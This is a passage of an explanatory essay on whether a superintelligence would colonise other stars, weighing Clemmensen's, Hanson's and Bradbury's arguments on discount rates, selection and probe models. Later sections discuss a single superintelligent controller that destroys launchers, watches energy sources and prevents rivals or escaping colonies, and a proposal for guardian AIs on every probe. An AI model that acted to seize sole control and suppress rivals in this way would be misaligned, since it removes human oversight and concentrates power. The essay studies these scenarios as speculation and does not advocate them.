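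A superintelligence could learn a lot without leaving home. It would need telescopes spread over about 20 million kilometres to pick out objects a metre across at the distance of the nearest star, but building them would be a small project for an agent that dismantles planets. Robert Bradbury, who argued with Hanson on the same mailing list in 1999, thought an advanced civilisation could see "literally everything in the Galaxy". Telescopes can't see under the ground, though, and their pictures of the nearest star are always 4.2 years old.

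Some people who expect advanced civilisations to stay compact think they would still send out probes. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, compares such a civilisation to a Greek city-state, which kept scouts abroad without conquering the places they visited. He expects it to watch the Galaxy with "big eyes", "big ears" and tiny interstellar monitors. This is much less than colonisation, because a monitor doesn't have to build an industry, but it is more than Clemmensen's superintelligence would do.

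### Answers that take too long at home

A colony could also send back the results of its own computing. Clemmensen assumed that the superintelligence could always get such results sooner by itself. This is true of short calculations, but not of long ones that it can share with the colony.

Suppose a job would take the whole home system N years. A colony with the same capacity starts work 52 years after launch, and its results begin to reach home in year 56.2. If N is less than 56.2, the home system finishes before any results arrive, and Clemmensen is right. If N is larger, the two systems together finish in (N + 56.2)/2 years, so a thousand-year job would take 528 years.

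More colonies would save more time. Ivliev estimates that about 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light years. At a tenth of light speed, probes could reach all of them, build for ten years and have results home within 1,110 years of launch. If each colony matched the home system's capacity, they could finish a job that would take the home system a million years in about 1,200 years. Most nearby stars are much dimmer than the Sun, but if the average colony had only a hundredth of the home system's capacity, the job would still take only about 11,000 years.

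Hanson put this argument to Bradbury in September 1999. Bradbury expected advanced civilisations to surround their stars with Dyson shells (layers of solar collectors and computers) and then stop expanding. Hanson replied that some problems must be so hard that an agent would solve them sooner by sending out probes to turn the universe into computers.

Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Dyson shells are possible*, argued that probably only a small set of problems divides into parts that need little communication with each other. Computers within one shell could exchange huge amounts of data, but the links between shells would be worse by more than the difference between a fibre cable and a telegraph wire. He concluded that a civilisation would gain much more by improving its computers at home than by colonising the nearest stars. When Hanson (1999), in *What Do Advanced Aliens Want?*, asked for "some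 analysis", Bradbury admitted that it was "just my gut feeling".

### Which problems can two stars share?

A search through molecules is easy to divide between distant systems. Suppose a superintelligence wants the best catalyst among 10^20 candidates. It sends the colony a rule that generates half of them and tests the other half itself. The colony tests its half and sends back the best one. This takes only two short messages, and neither system has to wait for the other while testing.

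A single mind with one shared memory is hard to divide between stars. Before one part of the mind changes the memory, it has to check that no other part is using it. In a computer the size of the Earth, each check takes less than a tenth of a second for the round trip at the speed of light, so a million checks in a row take about a day. Between the nearest stars, each check takes 8.4 years, and a million take 8.4 million years.

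In a later post Bradbury gave molecular modelling as an example of a problem that divides well, because each part of the model affects only its neighbours. That works inside one computer, but if a superintelligence split a single model between two stars, some neighbouring parts would be 4.2 light years apart, and the time signals took to travel between them would delay the whole model. Running many separate models would avoid this delay.

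In his 1999 review of very large computers, Sandberg measures delay by the number of steps a processor can take while a signal crosses the system. He puts this number at about one for the human brain and three for the Internet of the time. For two computers at neighbouring stars, each taking a billion steps a second, it is about 10^17. He also estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. A mind that stretched to the nearest star would need 4.2 years for a thought that takes a person a tenth of a second.

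Bradbury was right that a colony can't take part in the fast thinking of a mind at home. His claim that few problems can be split into parts and worked on separately is harder to judge, because nobody has a list of the problems a superintelligence would want to solve. The claim also matters less than he supposed, because even if only one problem in a million could be split well, an agent that cared about that problem would have a use for a colony.

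The agent also did not have to choose between better computers and more of them. On 20 September Hanson asked Bradbury to assume that a mature system spends less than 0.1% of its resources on a probe and can reach over a billion other systems before it meets competitors. Every colony could then make its computers as dense as Bradbury wanted and still spend less than 0.1% of its resources on the next launch.

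### Bringing mass home

Clemmensen's other kind of return was mass, and Bradbury gave a reason for wanting it. The computers in a Dyson shell need radiators to shed waste heat, and cooler radiators have to be larger. Bradbury thought the solar system had too little metal for radiators that would keep its computers near the temperature of empty space, so they would run 10 to 40 degrees warmer and less efficiently. The only remedies were to make heavier elements locally, which is slow, or to bring them from elsewhere, which he called "very expensive".

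The gain from importing metal would be modest. A computer at half the temperature uses half as much energy to erase each bit, but it needs 16 times the radiator area to lose the same heat. If radiators used most of the metal, a superintelligence would have to import the metal of about 15 other systems to double its computing at home. If it left that metal in place and built computers around those 15 stars, it could multiply its total computing by about 16. Imports make sense mainly for an agent that needs all its computing in one place.

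Whether shipping takes a lot of energy depends on the speed. The cargo in the table is fusion fuel. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, calculates that a mixture of helium and hydrogen would yield about 1.3 × 10^14 joules per kilogram. The probe travels out at a tenth of light speed and spends ten years building the colony, which then sends the fuel home at the speed shown.

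| Cargo speed (share of light speed) | Energy to launch 1 kg | Share of the fuel's own energy | Years from probe launch to first delivery | Value left at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 × 10^14 J | 350% | 94 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 4.5 × 10^12 J | 3.5% | 472 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 × 10^10 J | 0.03% | 4,252 | 3 × 10^(-19) |

Shipping fuel home from a colony quickly uses more energy than the fuel contains. Shipping it slowly uses hardly any, but only a very patient agent would wait for it. Because the launch energy would come from the colony's star, even a shipment that uses more energy than it delivers could leave the home system with more energy.

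This lets us test Clemmensen's claim that returned mass would come too late. A colony that used the whole output of a Sun-like star could, with perfect efficiency, launch about 2.7 × 10^21 kilograms a year at 1% of light speed, which is more than the mass of the asteroid belt. Compared with the 2,650 kilograms that the probe took from home, these deliveries are worth waiting for unless mass at home can grow by more than about 9% a year for nearly five centuries. Mass at home can double only 44 times, which limits its average growth over that period to 6.5% a year, so Clemmensen's claim fails for a patient agent.

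The superintelligence would still have to catch the cargo, which would arrive with as much power as the Sun gives off, so a smaller delivery would be wiser. A billionth as much cargo would still be about a billion times the probe's mass every year, though it would lower the break-even growth rate to roughly 4.5%.

A civilisation faces the same choice between importing resources and using them where they are on a larger scale. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry most galaxies out of reach, so the physicist Dan Hooper, in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018), considered moving stars to a central home at up to a tenth of light speed. He estimated that this could give a civilisation several thousand times as much starlight in our local group of galaxies 30 billion years from now as it would otherwise have. *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) replies that the civilisation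 could instead move to a rich cluster of galaxies and use the stars there.

### Moving house

A colony doesn't need to send anything back if the superintelligence itself moves there. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, lists a fading home star and a nearby supernova among the reasons a long-lived civilisation might have to leave.

Moving a population takes little energy for a civilisation that uses a whole star's output. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated in *Lazarus Stars* that accelerating ten billion people to a tenth of light speed, with as much spacecraft mass per person as on the International Space Station, would take 4.5 × 10^29 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about 20 minutes. Harry allowed ten times the mass and included braking, which raises the figure to about seven hours of the Sun's output.

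Minds that run as software would be lighter still. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) cites estimates that a human brain holds hundreds of terabytes and a gram of DNA can store hundreds of petabytes. On those estimates, ten billion minds would fit into about ten tonnes of DNA, the mass of four of the probes in the earlier example.

*Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) describes a proposal by Hansen and Zuckerman that a civilisation should wait for a small, long-lived star to pass nearby. They estimated that waiting could cut the distance to travel a hundredfold. A ship that covered that shorter distance in the same time would need only a ten-thousandth of the energy.

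Ćirković doubts that a fading star would force anyone to leave. Fusion in stars releases less than 1% of their mass as energy, and he argues that an efficient civilisation could get at least ten times as much from the gravity of the burnt-out remnant. Harry proposes fusing gas from the giant planets instead, which could replace the sunlight that falls on the Earth for 9.1 quadrillion years. But an agent that used as much power as the whole Sun gives off would burn the same fuel in about four million years. A civilisation that uses little power could therefore easily stay at home after the Sun fades, but Clemmensen's superintelligence would use much more because it wants as much computing as possible.

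The Sun's decline is billions of years away, so it hardly matters today to an agent that discounts the future at even a millionth of a percent a year. But it will matter if the agent is still there when it happens, because the benefit of moving will then be only decades away.

### When nothing has to come back

Suppose a superintelligence wants as many theorems proved as possible and doesn't care where. A colony that proves theorems for a billion years and never sends one home has done what the superintelligence wanted. Hanson pointed out to Bradbury that valuing computing as a means to other ends is very different from valuing only computing.

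Olson shows how much can depend on whether a colony has to report back. Because the universe is expanding, a colony far enough away could never get a signal back to its founder. If a civilisation expands at a constant speed v, given as a fraction of the speed of light, the share of its final territory that can ever signal home is

1/(1 + v)³

This is 75% at a tenth of light speed, 30% at half of light speed, and an eighth close to light speed. Gravity holds our local group of galaxies together, so messages can go back and forth within it indefinitely.

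Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have some use for distant resources. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that such an agent could use them to calculate better plans for its home or build stronger defences around it. Olson observes that these benefits drop to zero where signals can no longer get home, but an agent that wanted computers to exist, no matter where, would keep expanding beyond that distance.

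Bradbury suggested that a superintelligence could colonise an imaginary solar system inside its own computers, which would take fewer resources and perhaps less time. In November 1999 Hanson replied that this works only for an agent that wants the "sensation" of colonising. An agent that wants real colonies would not accept a simulation, any more than many artists would settle for moving bits around in their heads. Bradbury agreed that real colonies would be desirable to an agent whose computers couldn't simulate them in enough detail.

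| What the superintelligence wants | Must something come back? | What a colony is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| To think as fast as possible as one mind | Yes | Very little, because distant computers can't keep up |
| To have as much computing as possible at home | Yes | Whatever mass or energy it ships back |
| Answers to long problems that divide well | Yes | A lot, even if it sends only short messages |
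| To have as much computing as possible anywhere | No | Everything it computes |
| For its knowledge to survive somewhere | No | A lot, if different disasters threaten it |

Clemmensen's premise is therefore true for the first three goals and false for the other two. But only the first goal gives the superintelligence a good reason to stay at home once its home system has stopped growing.

### Insurance and the meaning of self

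Suppose each star system has a 0.1% chance a year of losing everything its inhabitants know. A civilisation that stays in one system has a 37% chance of preserving its knowledge for 1,000 years. If it also has a copy at another star, the chance that at least one copy survives rises to 60%, and with ten colonies to over 99%. These figures assume that every copy exists from the start and that no disaster affects more than one system. Ivliev expects advanced civilisations to send out probes that need few resources for roughly this reason, while most of their computing may stay close together.

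By November 1999 Bradbury was asking when a civilisation should stop devoting resources to reducing its yearly risk of death. He argued that spreading out would probably raise that risk, because any "division of 'self'" would leave each part smaller and less intelligent than the whole. Hanson replied that this assumes nearly all advanced creatures care only about their own longevity and don't count computers around other stars as part of themselves. A creature that cared about its clan or species might act very differently.

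The two were partly talking about different things. A colony can preserve a civilisation's knowledge or goals, but a copy four light years away won't save a superintelligence that counts only the uninterrupted life of one fast mind as survival. Still, the division Bradbury feared would be slight if a probe took less than 0.1% of the home system. He and Ćirković later took much the same position in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, where they expected little gain from scattering pieces of a civilisation over the Galaxy.

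Harry also thinks spreading out is the greater danger, because people can predict astronomical disasters but can't predict what settlers will become. After a few million years, the settlers' descendants might come back with better weapons. He concludes that a civilisation should move all at once or not at all. However, people can't predict their own civilisation's future much better than their settlers'. Harry accepts that their civilisation can survive only if its chance of destroying itself each year is near zero, and a colony is good protection against that risk.

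### More like a child than a limb

In 1996 Sandberg compared spreading to another star system to "siring a child", because the communication delay would make the colony a very separate mind. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) similarly argues that colonies can no longer act together once light takes longer to travel between them than their cultures take to change, and that an "interstellar Napoleon" could not rule beyond the distance light travels in his lifetime.

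The colony may send little back. If it stopped sending results from the nearest star, the superintelligence would find out 4.2 years later. A fleet sent in response at a tenth of light speed would take another 42 years to arrive, giving the colony 46 years to prepare. Bradbury thought a distant mind would keep to its mission only if its designers had made it unable to modify itself.

Disloyalty reduces the probe's value less than one might expect, because the probe can stay mostly switched off during the flight, so its goals need not drift until the colony starts to grow. By contrast, if investors at home lost 2% of their wealth every year to taxes or theft, they would have to discount the whole wait at 2% or more. If a growing colony had a 10% chance each year of breaking away for good, it would send energy home for about ten years on average. Even if it sent only a millionth of its star's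 output, those ten years would return about 100 billion times the launch energy in the earlier example, before discounting.

Clemmensen's single controller also has an advantage over a society of many investors. If the colonists traded equally with everyone at home, whoever paid for the probe would get only a small part of the benefit, so each investor might wait for somebody else to pay. A superintelligence that controls the whole system would receive the whole benefit.

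The danger that the colony becomes a rival is harder to dismiss. A colony able to ship asteroid belts across interstellar space could also use them as weapons. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would hold overwhelming power in the new colony and stop it from launching any probe without a copy of the guardian on board. It would enforce only a short code against acts such as seizing other people's resources or creating suffering on a huge scale, though it could also enforce contracts between star systems.

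Forethought sees serious drawbacks in the plan. A bad code might become permanent, and a flaw shared by every guardian would threaten every colony. The guardians would probably need to watch all large industrial sites. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the code.

How much a colony's loyalty matters depends on what the superintelligence wants. If it wants theorems proved and doesn't care where, it loses nothing when a colony declares independence but keeps proving them, though it loses a great deal if the colony adopts another goal and uses its star for that instead. If it cares above all about remaining the only power within reach of its home, it has a reason never to create a colony, however patient it is and however much the colony would send back.

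## Would competition favour patient agents?

Clemmensen's argument works only if every superintelligence puts almost no weight on late returns. Hanson gave a reason to expect the opposite in his reply of 9 September 1996. He wrote that discount rates are "evolutionarily endogenous", meaning that competition between agents shapes them over time. If a star system contains many agents with different discount rates, those with the rates that best fit the feasible growth rate will come to dominate. Once growth stops, agents that care about longer and longer timescales will win, until they begin to find other stars attractive.

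An agent can lose this competition by being too patient as well as too impatient. Suppose capital at home doubles every year, and one agent values returns in year 50 as much as returns today and never checks what else its capital could earn. It invests in a probe that returns 1,000 times the investment in year 50, but by then its neighbours' capital has multiplied about 10^15 times. If capital at home grew by only 1% a year, the same agent would easily outgrow its neighbours.

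### Two lineages with different saving rates

Suppose two lineages of machines share a star system. A lineage is an agent together with all the copies and successors that inherit its preferences. Each unit of capital produces 0.1 units of output a year, and a lineage can either turn this output into more capital or consume it, meaning use it for anything else. The lineages differ only in pure time preference, which is 1% a year for the patient one and 5% for the impatient one. If both have an η of 1, then under the Ramsey rule each grows at the return on capital minus its pure time preference. The patient lineage therefore saves 90% of its output and grows by 9% a year, while the impatient lineage saves half and grows by 5%.

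If the patient lineage starts with 1% of the capital, it owns half after 115 years and 99% after 230. The table shows its share when the whole economy's energy use, starting from humanity's present level, reaches the Sun's full output.

| Return on capital | Growth of the patient lineage | Growth of the impatient lineage | Years until the system is full | Patient lineage's share by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
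| 10% | 9% | 5% | 392 | 99.998% |
| 30% | 29% | 25% | 120 | 55% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% | 32 | 3.5% |

The patient lineage grows four percentage points faster in every row, so its final share depends on how many years the competition lasts. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because if industry grew as fast as some forecasts for an automated economy suggest, the solar system would fill up before patience had much effect on who owned it.

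Competition would then continue, mainly through trade. The impatient lineage would promise up to about 1.05 units next year for one unit now, and the patient lineage would lend one for as little as 1.01. Any repayment in between would suit both, so the impatient lineage would keep borrowing and gradually hand over its computers to repay its debts. As ownership shifted, longer missions would become worthwhile. For example, a colony that returns 10^16 times the launch energy every year after a delay of 1,000 years is a good investment at a discount rate of 1% a year but a bad one at 5%.

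A lineage with no pure time preference would do best. It would reinvest everything, and under the Ramsey rule its discount rate would equal its growth rate, which is high while the system is filling up and close to zero afterwards. Hanson wrote on 27 September that competition should make future discount rates track the local growth rate, and added that there are academic papers on the subject.

### What evolution did to human patience

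Those papers are about people. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) summarises an early one, from 1990, in which Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked how much one generation would save for the next if natural selection had shaped its preferences. They found that selection favours the saving rate that gives the highest consumption a population can sustain across generations. People who saved that much would discount at the long-run rate of population growth and give later generations no less weight. Using European population figures since 1500, Hansson and Stuart estimated this discount rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins points out that people in rich Western countries save much less than this theory predicts.

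In 1994, Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, proposed a more exact figure. He assumed that evolution had finished shaping human patience, so that people are indifferent between choices that do equally well at passing on their genes. He then considered a mother who gives up some resources now so that her daughter will have more on reaching the mother's present age. A daughter has only an even chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's, so the gift has to double during the wait to be worth making. If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at a rate n, the interest rate that leaves the mother indifferent is

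i = (ln 2)/T + n

Rogers took a generation length of 28.9 years from 1906 records for Taiwan and assumed that population growth in prehistory was close to zero. These figures gave a discount rate of 2.4% a year, which he thought agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates. He also calculated rates for different ages and delays, allowing for uncertainty about which relative would receive the benefit. A woman of 20 should discount a five-year delay at 5.9% a year. For delays of more than 50 years, people of all ages should discount at about 2% a year.

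Robson and Szentes (2008) refuted this prediction in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*. They pointed out that mothers have children at different ages. A 20-year-old with a newborn would be saving for a date 20 years away, so the interest rate would have to be 3.5% for the gift to double exactly. A 30-year-old would be saving for a date 30 years away, which would require a rate of 2.3%. No single rate fits both, so most mothers would strictly prefer to make either no gift of this kind or the largest one possible, and Rogers's equation would not hold for them.

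Robson and Szentes also found a mistake in how Rogers valued descendants. He had treated all children of the same age as equally valuable for passing on genes, but a child who inherits more is more likely to survive and have children. In their example, a species lives for at most three periods, and mothers save for their children but never in the way Rogers's equation requires. The interest rate then depends on how much survival at each age improves with extra resources, so evolution does not produce a general rate of 2%. However, they kept his basic approach and wrote that they believed in it strongly.

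Even if the figure had been right, it would not have applied to a machine that copies itself. The ln 2 is there because a child inherits half of each parent's genes. For a copy that inherits all of its parent's preferences, ln 2 would become ln 1, which is zero, leaving only the growth rate. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* reports a similar result for a single-sex model, in which transfers between generations lead to an interest rate equal to the population growth rate if nothing is wasted.

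Robson and Samuelson (2009) give the most general result in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*. They assume people can have children at various ages, and ask how many extra children would make up for having them a year later. A parent who waits may die first, and meanwhile everyone else's descendants are multiplying. So if each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population growth rate plus the mortality rate.

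That sum seems too small to explain how steeply people discount. Robson and Samuelson cite studies of people's choices that found discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year. Among hunter-gatherers, annual mortality ranges from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, and the human population hardly grew over most of its history.

Part of the explanation may be that people face many risks together, such as droughts and epidemics. Suppose 99% of a population survives in an ordinary year, but about once a century a disaster kills 90% of it, and in the long run the population neither grows nor shrinks. Average mortality is 1.9% a year, so growth plus mortality is also 1.9%. Yet in Robson and Samuelson's model, selection would favour a discount rate of 3.3%. The disaster hits early and late parents equally, so it doesn't affect which of them does better. But in ordinary years the population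 grows by 2.3% and mortality is 1%, so a parent who waits a year falls behind by 3.3%. If machines multiplied quickly between disasters that struck all of them, selection would likewise adapt them to the good years and make them less patient than their long-run growth would suggest.

Shared risk also slows a population's growth. In the extreme case, where each year either everyone survives or everyone dies, Robson and Samuelson show that the population is certain to die out eventually, even if its expected size keeps rising. A lineage confined to one star faces a risk of this kind, which it could mostly avoid by spreading over many stars. Selection could therefore favour lineages that settle other stars even if they are no more patient than the rest.

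These models describe where evolution should end up, but it has been slow to produce long-term planning. *Long Views Are Coming*, a later post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says that almost all the behaviour competition has produced so far is focused on the short term. Animals' brains evolved to plan short parts of a chase or a fight. Farmers had to learn to save grain for the winter, and today's organisations can reliably manage plans of only a few years. The post still argues that agents who plan well for the distant future will dominate if competition continues for long enough. On this evidence, their dominance could take much longer to arrive than it takes to fill a solar system with computers.

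### A race between colonies

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) turns his short reply into a mathematical model of probes that land at empty stars, grow into colonies and launch more probes. He assumes that colonists' values differ or change over time, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. Nobody can reserve an empty star, so the first probe to land keeps it. In the basic model, every star offers the same resources, technology no longer improves, and colonisation has gone on for so long that only descendants of the fastest colonists are still at the front.

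A colony grows for s years and then launches its probes. R(s) is what it can spend on them after paying for a launcher, and C is the cost of each probe. A is the number of probes that have to set out for one to survive a journey of x light years. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is then

G = R(s) / (C × A)

If the probes travel at a speed v, the time from one landing to the next is

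T = s + x/v

This leaves out the time a probe needs to stop, which Hanson counts as part of s. The front advances x light years every T years. The colonists at the front are those whose choices maximise x/T while keeping G at 1 or above, since below 1 their lineage would die out.

At the greatest possible speed, G is exactly 1, meaning that however many probes a colony launches, on average only one survives to found a new colony. If two survived, the colony could expand faster by launching its probes a little sooner or sending them a little further, since it could lose more of them and still replace itself.

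In one example, a newly landed colony has a thousandth of the resources needed to launch one probe. Its resources double every year for 40 years and then grow by 10% a year. Its probes travel at half the speed of light, and accidents destroy half of the remaining probes every ten light years. The colony sends all its probes to the distance at which one is expected to survive.

| Years of growth before launch | Probes launched | Distance (light years) | Years from landing to landing | Speed of the front (share of light speed) |
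|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,049 | 100 | 221 | 0.455 |
| 30 | 1.1 million | 200 | 431 | 0.465 |
| 40 | 1.1 billion | 300 | 641 | 0.469 |
| 50 | 3.0 billion | 315 | 680 | 0.463 |
| 100 | 440 billion | 387 | 874 | 0.443 |

The fastest colonists launch after 40 years at each star, just as their growth slows. Small differences in speed add up. Over 100,000 light years, a lineage that waits 40 years arrives about 1,700 years before one that waits 30, while the stars there are still unclaimed.

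Because so many probes are lost, protecting them better is extremely valuable. If a tougher probe suffers accidents half as often per light year, the number needed for one survivor falls to its square root. In the example, a colony sending probes 300 light years at a time could send about 33,000 tough probes instead of 1.1 billion ordinary ones, so it would be willing to spend up to 33,000 times as many resources on each.

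### Why the launch waits

When accidents are equally likely in every light year, the front moves fastest if each colony launches when the number of probes it could launch has its highest average growth rate since landing. Waiting raises this average while current growth is above it and lowers it once current growth is below it. In the example, current growth falls from 69% to 10% a year in year 40, when the average is 52%, so launching in that year gives the fastest front.

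Hanson reaches the same conclusion by asking how a colony should divide its output between more capital and more probes. Suppose the value of a launched probe falls by some percentage, the discount rate, for every year the colony delays. As long as capital grows faster than the discount rate, the colony should put everything into capital. When the growth rate falls to the discount rate, it should spend almost all of its capital on probes at once. If the discount rate is also falling, a small part of the capital should stay behind and keep growing.

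At a discount rate of 52%, a probe launched a year from now is worth 59% of one launched today. While capital doubles every year, the colony can wait a year and launch two probes instead of one. Those two are worth 1.19 probes launched today, so it should wait. When capital grows by only 10% a year, waiting yields the equivalent of 0.66 probes launched today, so the colony should launch now.

Hanson concludes that colonists with these preferences wouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. He proves this for a front that loses probes at a constant rate per light year and for a steady wave of colonisation far from its origin. So Clemmensen would be right even about agents that had evolved to colonise space, while their home economy was booming.

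Patient agents wait in Hanson's model because nearly all probes die and every extra one adds another chance of success. Capital spent on one probe today could have funded two next year, so launching early leaves the lineage with fewer future colonies. The patient agent in the earlier example launched at once because doing so set its economy back by only 18.5 hours and a second probe to the same star would have added nothing. A superintelligence with very reliable probes, or with only a few stars in reach, would also have less reason to wait.

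Hanson admits that the model is weakest when applied to the first launch. Technology would probably still be improving, and agents at home might be much more averse to risk than the model assumes. They also wouldn't yet have been through the selection the model describes, so their preferences might be quite different from those of their descendants at the front.

### Infinite patience, with a condition

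Far from the starting point, the colonisation wave settles into a steady shape that moves outwards at a constant speed. The value of a colony then depends only on how far it is behind the front. Hanson describes the result as "infinite patience", though this applies only to investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

Suppose the front moves at 0.469 of light speed, as in the fastest row of the table. In 1,000 years it will be 469 light years further out. A new colony at the front today is worth exactly as much to its founders as a new colony at the front then. A colony founded then at today's position would be worth almost nothing to them, because the front would already be far away.

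In Hanson's equations, the discount rate for a benefit that stays in one place equals the growth rate of local capital at launch, which is 52% a year in the example. At that rate, a benefit ten years away keeps only about 0.5% of its value. These colonists would therefore refuse to build a factory that took ten years to return 100 times its cost, unless its product helped them catch up with the front.

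Competition at the front therefore produces agents that would work for a million years to stay ahead but wouldn't wait ten years to improve the place where they live, so they aren't patient in the ordinary sense. Their preference for being close to the front weakens as their lineages drop behind, and later generations stay longer at each star, but they still hurry after the colonisation wave. Clemmensen assumed that steep discounting would keep a superintelligence at home, whereas in Hanson's model colonists leave because they discount very steeply.

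The model is less informative about what happens after the front has passed. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a plainer version of the argument, suggests that a few colonists may stay where they landed and develop their star. They use so few resources that the race selects only weakly against staying, and once established they can fight off later arrivals. Their preferences would depend on hard-to-predict details of how colonists' behaviour varies, so they could be almost arbitrary. Even if Hanson is right about the front, most settled space could eventually belong to agents whom competition had only weakly selected for patience.

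Hanson is not very confident in the whole picture. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

### A controller without rivals

Clemmensen answered Hanson's 1996 reply the same day by pointing out that Clemmensen's scenario has a single controller. That controller has no neighbours, so it can't lose its computers to a more patient rival. If its discount rate is 50% a year, nothing outside it will ever lower the rate.

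Hanson tried to find competition inside the controller instead. He told Clemmensen on 10 September that even one person can act like a weighted average of many preferences. Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence would control its own architecture. Selection needs parts that differ, pass on their differences, and gain or lose resources because of them. A controller able to inspect and redesign all its parts could prevent any of these conditions.

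It is less clear that a real superintelligence would have such control. On 22 September, Clemmensen argued that it could understand and reprogram itself, unlike a person or a company. Hanson asked why it should understand itself any better than people do. A mind complex enough to run a solar system might be too complex for any of its parts to check completely. Sandberg, whom Clemmensen quoted on 10 September, expected a superintelligence to share the world with many lesser minds, down to "trillions of lilliputs", because engineers would first build a long succession of improving minds. In that case, a controller would have to prevent competition among minds that already existed.

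Hanson's idea of a weighted average also implies that, even without competition, a controller could value distant benefits if only a small part of it were patient. Suppose a controller gives 90% of the weight to parts that discount at 50% a year and 10% to parts that discount at 1%. For a benefit 56.2 years away, the impatient parts contribute almost nothing, while the patient parts contribute 10% of 0.57, so the benefit keeps 5.7% of its value. If growth at home has stopped and the colony yields 10^16 times the launch energy each year, its first year of output would still be worth about six million times the energy used, even if the patient parts had only a billionth of the weight.

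The controller could delete its patient parts, but it has little reason to. Those parts supply nearly all the weight it now gives to distant dates, so the plan it now prefers for the distant future is mostly the one they prefer. If it used its self-control to make sure it carried out its present plans, it would protect them. Clemmensen therefore needs a controller that is not just impatient on average but has no patient parts, however small, or has removed them for some other reason.

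### What would make them all impatient?

A lone controller isn't under pressure to be patient, but it could still have any discount rate. Clemmensen therefore still needed a process that would make superintelligences everywhere impatient, which Hanson had asked him for. Hanson wrote that evolutionary selection could make agents alike, but that it "seems to select exactly for the preferences you don't want".

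Clemmensen eventually replied that he had already named the process, the speed of a superintelligence's thought. All superintelligences would presumably think fast, but thinking fast makes an agent impatient only if it discounts by subjective time.

Opportunity cost is a better candidate for a reason to wait that all superintelligences would share. Physics is the same around every star, so young superintelligences everywhere might find that computers at home multiply faster than probes could. This would hold whatever their preferences, until the local material ran out at about the same stage in each system.

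A shared design method could have a similar effect, since every machine built by one civilisation might inherit the same discount factor per step from its training. However, designers around other stars would have no reason to pick the same factor, and some would notice that such a factor made their machines short-sighted.

So Hanson's reply succeeds against the claim that all superintelligences would stay at home, but it doesn't show that any particular one would leave. The discount rate depends on how a civilisation builds its machines, and Hanson's argument gives no reason to think it unlikely that a single civilisation would build a single controller with a rate of 50% a year.

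### Keeping everyone at home

An impatient controller would also have to stay in control. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson accepts that a strong and stable central government could block selection, and keep colonisation slow if it wanted to, for as long as it kept all colonists to nearly the same preferences. He thinks the crucial period would begin when competitive interstellar travel first became possible.

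During rapid growth, the controller could tolerate a few escapes, because if a rebel launched a probe, the home system could soon send much better ones and overrun the rebel's colony. As growth and innovation slowed, overtaking rebels would get harder. Once several groups with different aims were far enough away and moving fast enough, the home system could no longer reach them with threats or rewards, and competition would begin at the front of the expansion.

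The controller would therefore have to stop the rebels every year, since they would need to escape only once. If the chance of an escape were one in 100,000 each year, the controller would have about one chance in 22,000 of preventing every escape for a million years. The same arithmetic applies to changes in the controller's own preferences. If its discount rate drifted over time and was low enough for even one year in a million, it might launch a probe in that year, and the probe would keep going after the controller became impatient again.

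A controller could reduce these risks a good deal. It could destroy launchers, watch every large energy source, and correct errors in its own design, as computers already do with stored data. If it could cut the yearly chance of escape to one in a billion, it would have a 99.9% chance of preventing escape for a million years. Clemmensen's scenario needs control that is much more reliable than anything people have achieved, though not perfect for ever, and a controller that cares enough about keeping everyone at home to spend resources on it. An agent that is merely uninterested in other stars might not bother to stop one of its parts from sending a ten-kilogram probe.

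A patient controller might also keep control as it expands, by sending out exact copies of itself or putting a guardian on every probe, as Forethought proposes. Its colonies would then have no differences for selection to act on, and could settle the stars without becoming the hurried colonists Hanson predicts. The single-controller reply therefore counts as much against Hanson's prediction of how colonists would behave as against his prediction that they would leave.

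### Selection between star systems

Even if each star system had only one superintelligence, those in different systems could still compete. Suppose a million arise in the Milky Way and all but one choose to stay at home. That one sends out probes, and its colonies send out more. At a tenth of light speed, the probes could cross the Galaxy in about a million years. The other 999,999 could keep their own stars, but these would be only about one in 100,000 of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars, so almost all the settled stars would belong to the one that left.

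Selection between stars is stronger than selection inside a single system in one respect, since it requires no fighting or trade. A superintelligence that never launches a probe will only ever have one star, however well it uses it, while one that launches even a few successful probes can have millions. The winner doesn't need a low discount rate, because this selection favours any agent that sends out probes whose descendants also send out probes. An agent that enjoyed exploration for its own sake, or wanted to spread its knowledge to protect it from disasters, would win just as easily.

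Clemmensen's assumption that all superintelligences reach the same conclusion has to hold for every one of them, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. (How rare exceptions must be for the sky to look empty is a separate calculation.) Exceptions can also arise late. If a superintelligence stays at home for a billion years and then changes its mind, most of the stars around it may still be available.

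However, selection between stars can't alter the preferences of a superintelligence that stays at home. It can only change the share of settled stars that such agents hold, and only if another superintelligence within reach chooses to expand. If the first superintelligence in the Galaxy is also the only one, and it prevents rivals from arising at home, it has no competitors. Its discount rate will then be the one its makers gave it or the one it later chose.

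## Can a universal minimum discount rate be proved?

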